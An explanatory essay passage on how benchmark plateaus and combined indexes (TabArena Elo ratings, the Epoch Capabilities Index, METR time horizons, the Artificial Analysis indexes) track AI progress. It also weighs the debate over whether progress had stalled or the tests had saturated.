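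Researchers tried hard to change that by designing networks especially for tables. Many papers reported beating the trees, but independent comparisons usually contradicted them. In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?* (2022), Léo Grinsztajn, Edouard Oyallon and Gaël Varoquaux compared the two on 45 datasets of moderate size. Trees stayed ahead even after extensive tuning of both kinds of model. They handled useless columns better and were better at learning patterns with abrupt jumps.

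Nobody knew how far the scores in this case were from the ceiling, because nobody knew the Bayes error, the error rate that even a perfect method would have. There was also no human score for comparison. An observer could see that tree-based models were beating neural networks, but not how much a better method could improve on the trees.

By late 2026 the trees had lost their lead on the most widely used benchmark. TabArena has 51 datasets, which *TabPFN-3* (2026) says its maintainers selected from 1,053 candidates. Methods meet in pairs on each dataset and receive Elo ratings, as chess players do. The chance that a method rated R₁ beats one rated R₂ is

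P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R₁ − R₂)/400))

The ratings below come from *Thinking in Depth* (October 2026). Except for the foundation models, it tuned every method for each dataset and averaged the results over several versions.

| Method | Kind | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| TabFM | Foundation model | 1,883 |
| TabPFN-3 | Foundation model | 1,729 |
| TabPFN-2.6 | Foundation model | 1,670 |
| RealMLP | Network trained on each table | 1,558 |
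| TabM | Network trained on each table | 1,501 |
| LightGBM | Trees | 1,483 |
| CatBoost | Trees | 1,468 |

A tabular foundation model learns from a vast number of other tables beforehand, many of them artificial. It then takes the labelled rows of a new table as input and predicts the rest without changing its parameters. By the formula, TabFM's 400-point lead over LightGBM means that it should win about 91% of their comparisons. In November, *TabAbax* (2026) listed an even newer model, Kumo-Tabular, in first place. (Its rating of 1,957 isn't comparable with the October figures, because Elo ratings depend on which other methods are in the ranking.)

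Networks trained from scratch on each table had also matched or slightly outperformed the tree-based models. RealMLP's lead over LightGBM corresponds to winning about 61% of comparisons. The old result therefore partly reflected how people designed and trained such networks, much as ResNet-50's old score partly reflected its training recipe.

Many of the wins behind the new lead could be small, because an Elo rating measures how often a method wins, not by how much. *FTFM* (2026) found that part of the foundation models' reported performance comes from averaging several predictions. When each model made only one prediction per table, TabFM was no longer significantly better than the paper's own model. In another ranking in *TabAbax*, tuned and averaged CatBoost scored about the same as TabPFN-2.6 (1,169 against 1,174).

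TabArena also has no dataset with more than 100,000 rows, and its test rows come from the same source as its training rows. A bank that predicts next year's defaults from last year's customers faces a harder problem. The trees have clearly lost their general lead on tables like TabArena's, but these results don't show that they have lost it on very large or fast-changing tables.

### What the plateaus were evidence of

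Judging from these histories, a plateau well below the ceiling can be good evidence about the method people are using but poor evidence about what comes next. Hand-designed features never approached 80 on VOC, and base language models still do badly on the first ARC puzzles. Researchers were right to give up on those methods, but they would have been wrong to conclude that the whole field had reached its limit.

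The two inferences need different information. Many failed attempts to improve a method provide evidence about that method, since each attempt could have succeeded. They provide almost no evidence about methods that nobody has tried, or that depend on data and computers that don't exist yet. R-CNN needed ImageNet, and tabular foundation models needed training on huge collections of other tables. Studying only VOC scores or the performance of tree-based models would not have shown whether either was coming.

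A plateau may not even show that the current method has reached its limit. Gaussian speech models still improved with more data, and neural networks trained on single tables caught up with tree-based models. GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on ARC-AGI-3 tripled without any change to the model. A plateau is most directly evidence about one combination of method, data and test conditions.

Plateaus lasted where little was left to gain or where the test was flawed. The second plateau on VOC is one example. Another is part-of-speech tagging, where accuracy stayed near 97% even after researchers adopted neural networks. Meanwhile, object detection, speech recognition and language technology kept advancing on other tests.

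### Cases that people remember

All four plateaus ended, but this is weak evidence of how often plateaus end. People write histories of the ones that broke, not of methods that stalled on obscure datasets and were never replaced. The best available correction is the survey by Ott and colleagues, in which 39% of the curves with a long flat stretch later had a burst. That figure has its own problems, but it is a better starting point than four out of four.

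Selection also makes warning signs look more reliable than they are. Suppose that 30% of plateaus end within five years, and that some sign appears before 90% of those endings. In a collection of famous breakthroughs, the sign would seem almost infallible. If it also appears during 60% of the plateaus that last, then

P(end | sign) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 39%

The sign would raise the probability that a plateau will end from 30% to only 39%. To measure a sign's false alarm rate, researchers would have to list every benchmark that was flat on some past date, record which ones showed the sign, and check whether each plateau later ended.

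### Signs visible in advance

How far scores are from the maximum is the most useful sign of whether a plateau will end, but mainly for ruling out large gains. Scores can't rise much on a test that is nearly solved, as VOC was around 2018. Where people do far better than machines, as they did on ARC-AGI and Switchboard, scores can certainly still rise. But that gap lasted throughout each plateau, so nobody could have used it to predict when the plateau would end.

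Gains that come mostly from combining existing systems are a sign that a method has little room left to improve. Such gains appeared on VOC and in the speech systems of 2004. They don't show that a replacement is near. Combining systems was also part of the winning approach in the 2026 ARC contests.

Success on a neighbouring task looks more promising as a sign that a plateau will end. The ImageNet result came about a year before R-CNN, and neural networks did well at recognizing individual speech sounds before they took over the transcription of whole telephone calls. But although networks beat older methods on one kind of data after another from 2012 onwards, they took about a decade to do so on tables.

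A fair comparison on a smaller version of the same task is probably the best of these signs. Seide and colleagues showed the advantage of neural networks on 309 hours of speech, before networks held the record. The first TabPFN, in 2022, did very well against tuned tree-based models but could handle only about 1,000 training rows. In both cases the new method won under equal conditions, but researchers still had to make it work at full size. That step often fails. For example, the new optimizers that Wen and colleagues tested lost most of their advantage as language models grew.

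## Measures that join benchmarks together to follow long-run progress

A benchmark can track progress only while models score between its floor and its ceiling. OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning. Neither test would show that the newer model in each pair is more capable. Combined indexes address this problem by linking easy tests to hard ones through the models that took both. The resulting curve can run for years without reaching a maximum, but its shape depends on assumptions about how a point on one test compares with a point on another.

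### Putting overlapping tests on one scale

In their Rosetta Stone paper of 2025, Ho and colleagues apply the logistic curve to whole benchmarks:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. If a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, its slope is steep, and a small gain in capability takes a model from a low score to a high one.

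Researchers observe only the scores, so they have to estimate the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. The fitting procedure starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to reduce the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, and so would stretching the scale while shrinking the slopes in proportion. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1, which sets the scale.

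An invented example with two tests and three models shows how the linking works:

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | not tested |
| Middle model | 88% | 27% |
| New model | not tested | 73% |

If the easy test has difficulty 0 and both tests have a slope of 1, the old model's capability is 0 and the middle model's is 2. The middle model's score of 27% on the hard test puts it one unit below that test's difficulty, so the difficulty is 3. The new model is one unit above that difficulty, at 4. Capability therefore rises by 2 at each step, a comparison we can make even though the old and new models never took the same test.

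But if the hard test has a slope of 2, its difficulty is 2.5 and the new model's capability is 3, so the second step is half as big as the first. Both versions fit the four scores perfectly. Giving the new model the easy test could help distinguish them, since it should score 98.2% in the first case and 95.3% in the second, but a few wrong labels could hide that difference.

Real data contain more links. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, with at least four scores per model. These scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and few benchmarks include scores for both early and recent models.

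The Epoch Capabilities Index is a continuously updated version of the same idea. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives every other model a range of plausible values relative to those two. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end are weak evidence of capability. How quickly scores rise with the index varies a lot between benchmarks. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and the first ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, but going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

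### The trend and the test for acceleration

Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the distance from GPT-4.5, at 2.09, to GPT-5, at 2.65. The fit used no release dates or compute figures, so it did not assume steady progress. It also predicted scores fairly well, explaining an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 results.

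To look for an acceleration, the researchers fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, estimated the breakpoint's date from the data, and compared the slopes. They tried this first on simulated data. When the pace of progress doubled, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. But it also gave a false positive in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. So even if it never missed a real acceleration, a positive result would multiply the odds that one had occurred by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6.

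On the real data, the method put the breakpoint in April 2024, when the pace rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The ratio of 1.95 was just short of the 2 that the researchers required. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a similar acceleration in the index, 90% in April 2024, and a 40% acceleration that October in a separate measure, METR's time horizon.

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's measure, checks it against Epoch AI's index. This check is weaker than it looks, because Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists METR's time horizons as a component of the index. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* found that almost all trends were linear, with no change of regime. But it left out agent tasks, where much of the recent progress has been, and had too few very hard questions to measure the strongest models well. Progress probably accelerated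 in 2024, at least on the kinds of tasks that these indexes emphasize, but the size of the acceleration is uncertain.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit organization that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes people. It times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits this curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log h − log t)))

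Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The equation has the same form as the Epoch index's, but METR measures difficulty directly instead of inferring it from other models' scores.

A model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily be trusted with two-hour tasks. According to figures that tdo (2025) collected in *tdko's Shortform* when GPT-5 came out, the model's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, but only 25 minutes for 80% success.

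METR's original March 2025 paper found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* puts the more recent doubling time at 3.5 months, or about tenfold growth a year.

The growth rate is more reliable than the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, some of which rest on a few attempts or on a guess. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that remains untested.

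Multiplying a task's human completion time by a given factor also does not always add the same difficulty for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks, using a flexible curve in place of METR's straight-line relationship between log time and difficulty. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for models as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

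Another problem is the small number of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* argues that 14 of them dominated the debate about AI in 2025. A 50% success rate measured on 14 tasks has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. The essay also suggests that the time horizon may tell us little more than plain accuracy does.

### Whether METR's own tasks ran out

In early 2026, METR's task set had too few hard tasks to measure the most capable models reliably. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledged that even the updated set had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the set "now nearly saturated". According to tokenfeed's *The benchmarks have blinked first*, METR estimated in March that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of 16 hours or more, beyond what METR's tasks could measure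 reliably.

Saturation may not flatten a time horizon as it does a percentage score, because a time horizon has no maximum. As a model comes to succeed at nearly all the tasks, its estimated horizon can keep rising while the margin of error grows rapidly. The central estimates alone might therefore show the steepest progress when they are no longer reliable.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that adding longer tasks probably cannot work forever, because most jobs that take a person more than 16 hours are not self-contained. It suggests alternatives such as having AI judges estimate difficulty or observing real use. METR did add longer tasks in November 2026, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, though the full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's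 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. In this case, harder tasks revealed progress that the old set could no longer measure.

### The Artificial Analysis Progress Index

Artificial Analysis launched its Progress Index on 27 October 2026. Like the Epoch index, it uses item response theory to put models released years apart on one scale. Artificial Analysis uses its own evaluations, whereas Epoch AI combines its own tests with outside leaderboards and developers' reports. Having one company run the tests should make the conditions more uniform, but that company's choice of tests also shapes the whole scale.

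The older Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis still publishes, shows why a separate measure was useful. It is a weighted average of current tests, which the company replaces as they go out of date. Version 5 dropped three tests and added or upgraded five. The best model's lead over the best open-weight model (one whose developer publishes its parameters or plans to) grew from 3 points in version 4.3 to 12 in version 5, largely because the tests had changed. Globaia, which runs a public dashboard of AI progress, switched from the Intelligence Index to the Epoch index in November 2026 because version 5 covered only the newest models.

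### Whether any scale has equal steps

Words such as "linear", "exponential" and "flattening" compare the sizes of steps, so they need a scale on which equal steps mean equal amounts, such as degrees Celsius for temperature. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no such scale. A model that scores higher than another is probably better, but we can't tell from the scores how much better.

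The rows below illustrate all three words with the same three models. The first gives the capabilities Ho and colleagues estimated. The second converts capability, C, into a time horizon in minutes using their formula, e^(3.69C − 4.58). The third gives the predicted score on a test with difficulty 0 and slope 1.

| Scale | GPT-4 | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | First gain | Second gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
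| Capability index | 1.60 | 2.09 | 2.65 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Time horizon | 4 minutes | 23 minutes | 181 minutes | 19 minutes | 158 minutes |
| Score on an easy test | 83.2% | 89.0% | 93.4% | 5.8 points | 4.4 points |

Progress is nearly even in the first row, explosive in the second and slowing in the third.

Better data would not show which row is right. Suppose someone proposes that true capability is T = e^C. Replacing C with ln T in the index equation leaves every predicted score the same, so no benchmark result could support one scale over the other. The index has definite intervals only because it assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same curve, differing only in position and steepness. Lewis sees little reason why a science quiz and a coding test should share a curve. The data also hardly help to choose the curve, since a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fits the scores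 in the Rosetta Stone paper about as well as the logistic curve.

The tests also change in response to the models. Benchmark builders want to separate the best current models, so they choose tasks near those models' limits. For example, Artificial Analysis took a set of 70 physics problems called CritPt and dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved in every attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61% on the remaining 40. If it also solved the other 30, it would score about 78% on the full set. An index can correct for the change in difficulty, but the correction depends on accurate estimates of the new test's difficulty and slope.

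Lewis thinks this may explain the apparent acceleration in 2024. Many benchmarks released from that year on test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the strengths of the reasoning models that appeared at the same time. These benchmarks also separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. METR's measure similarly joins two groups of tasks, very short software actions and longer engineering problems, and its trend steepens near the point where models move from one group to the other. The two measures could therefore agree because they share a fault. Lewis calls this explanation far from conclusive, since a real acceleration would produce much the same pattern.

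He also objects to treating time horizons as a direct measure of capability. METR estimated a time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that one update would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which most people would find absurd. Measuring capability by the logarithm of the horizon avoids this problem, but then the exponential trend becomes linear.

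A scale can rank models almost perfectly and still give badly wrong rates of change. In the economics paper *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) estimated how fast the price of AI services fell after adjusting for the models' quality. Leaving out benchmarks with signs of contamination hardly changed the ranking of models, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two versions. But it changed the spacing between models enough to move the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year, compared with a main estimate of a 0.73 log point fall a year.

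### Replies to the objection

Some readers of Lewis's essay replied that the exact shape of the curve rarely matters, because if nearly every measure is still rising, a policymaker can expect more capable models without knowing whether the true curve is straight. That is enough for someone who needs only the direction, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether progress is speeding up. One reader also pointed out that AI writing had hardly improved even though measurable proxies such as grammar and vocabulary had.

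Others pointed to the agreement between measures. In the Rosetta Stone paper, estimated capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, much as scores on different human intelligence tests rise together. Lewis accepts this as evidence for a general factor. It is weaker evidence that the scales have equal intervals, because two scales can agree closely if both are distorted in the same way.

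Epoch AI is more positive about its index and describes the scale as linear, meaning that a 10-point gain should be equally "impressive" anywhere on it. This is hard to test because people's sense of what is impressive is vague. Epoch AI adds that other things people care about may not change linearly with index points. When the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

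The most useful suggestion was to test the conclusion as an economist would, by changing the assumptions and checking whether it still holds. Researchers could refit the index with other curves, or score each model only on benchmarks that existed before it. Lewis expects the 2024 acceleration to appear in both tests, though perhaps a little weaker. He says this would not prove that the acceleration is real, but that if it disappeared under a different curve, that would be strong evidence that it isn't.

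A more practical version of the objection, known as the y-axis problem, concerns how people build benchmarks. The mix of tasks is often arbitrary, so a 20-point jump could reflect broad improvement or mastery of one trick that 60 similar problems require. Averaging may not cancel such distortions, because 20 benchmarks built in similar ways might amount to only three independent ones. This suggests using ordinary benchmarks to rank models and mark milestones, and preferring measures with natural units, such as hours of work saved. One could also compare what two models produce on the same task.

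The objection is correct about intervals, I would say, if that word has its strict meaning, but many useful claims survive it.

The scale doesn't affect forecasts of when models will complete a particular set of tasks, or estimates of how many months one laboratory is behind another.

### What one number leaves out

Even a scale with equal steps would reduce many skills to one number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. They cite an analysis of similar data that found a second dimension behind the scores, with strong coding at one end and strong vision and mathematics at the other.

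Models that nearly tie on a combined measure can be far apart on its components. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index with 58 points, one more than GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra had the best score on the hard CritPt problems, 72%, which was 11 points above Opus 5.5's.

Epoch AI also warns that its index can give a low score to a highly specialized model that is very capable in its field. Someone choosing a model for a particular job would therefore learn more from tests of similar work than from the combined score.

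### The case that progress had hit a wall

If new models are no better than old ones at anything, every scale that preserves the models' order shows a flat line. Whether progress is slowing can depend on the choice of scale, so "progress has stopped" is easier to test than "progress is slowing". It also matters whether a claim concerns one method or the whole field.

In March 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. His best argument was that "scaling laws" are observed regularities, not laws of nature, and that they describe how well models predict text, not how well they understand it. Larger models had improved less on truthfulness and reasoning than on other measures. He recommended combining neural networks with systems that manipulate explicit symbols and rules.

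Marcus's claim has held up fairly well for base language models, which grew enormously and still do badly on the first ARC-AGI puzzles, but it was wrong about deep learning in general. GPT-4 arrived a year after he made it, and by 2025 the leading models, which were still deep neural networks, had made very large gains on new mathematics contests. Marcus could fairly reply that many of these later systems now write and run ordinary programs, which resembles the hybrid he had recommended.

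In November 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that leading laboratories were getting smaller gains than they had hoped from larger training runs. OpenAI's next big model, code-named Orion, had reportedly improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. These reports were stronger evidence than a flat benchmark because they drew on people who had seen unreleased models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had championed scaling, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off.

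OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. On the scale in the Rosetta Stone paper, it scored 2.09, compared with 1.77 for GPT-4o, so the larger training run had still helped. But o1, a reasoning model released two months earlier, scored 2.28. The reports were largely right that larger training runs had become a less rewarding way to improve models.

Many people took them to mean that AI as a whole was slowing down, but OpenAI's announcement of o3 within weeks showed that this was wrong. CIO Dive, summarizing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the best score on a test of fixing real software problems rose from 4.4% at the end of 2023 to nearly 72% with o3, though changes in the test and its setup probably account for part of the rise. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line fitted to frontier capability in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated capability over the following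 year. The Reuters report had described the laboratories' turn to reasoning models, so its readers had some warning.

GPT-5's release in August 2025 restarted the argument. People had waited more than two years for a successor to GPT-4, and it was only a modest improvement on models released months earlier. Its time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4. A commenter on tdo's figures noted that the best SWE-bench score was about 75%, while a well-known forecast of very fast progress had required 85% by the end of that month.

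Those comparisons were accurate and were reasonable evidence against the fastest forecasts, but poor evidence that progress had stalled. From o3 in April to GPT-5 in August, capability rose from 2.51 to 2.65, or about 0.45 units a year. That was below the average of 0.55 but above the pace before 2024. The step to GPT-5 looked small partly because OpenAI had released so many models since GPT-4.

Two weeks after GPT-5's release, Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that time horizons had not reached eight hours, as he had thought they might by then. But they were doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer history. He concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps.

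By early 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The METR researcher who wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again* made forecasts for the year on 14 January and a month later found them "much too conservative". Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours. In August 2025 one reader doubted that any model would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon that year. None did, but Claude Mythos Preview came close by March 2026.

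### The case that the tests had run out

People on the other side of the dispute said that scores were flattening because the tests were saturated. Their best evidence was that models with nearly equal scores on an old test often differed widely on a harder one. But if this explanation is applied to every plateau, no result could count as evidence of a stall, so the claim has to come with a prediction that models will keep improving on harder tasks.

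METR's February 2026 statement that its tasks were nearly used up passed that check, since the longer tasks in its November update showed further growth, but the statement covered only one set of tasks. In October, the best scores on the percentage-scored tests in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index ranged from 33% to 78%, so evaluators could still build tests that the leading models failed. Such tests may not stay difficult for long, as the rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

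The dispute is now moving to tasks that a program can't grade. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm. METR's November update included some of these harder tasks. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

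One could reasonably argue from these results that training on checkable tasks will stall on work that depends on judgement. Repeating the same tasks with later models would test this claim, which applies only to that training method.
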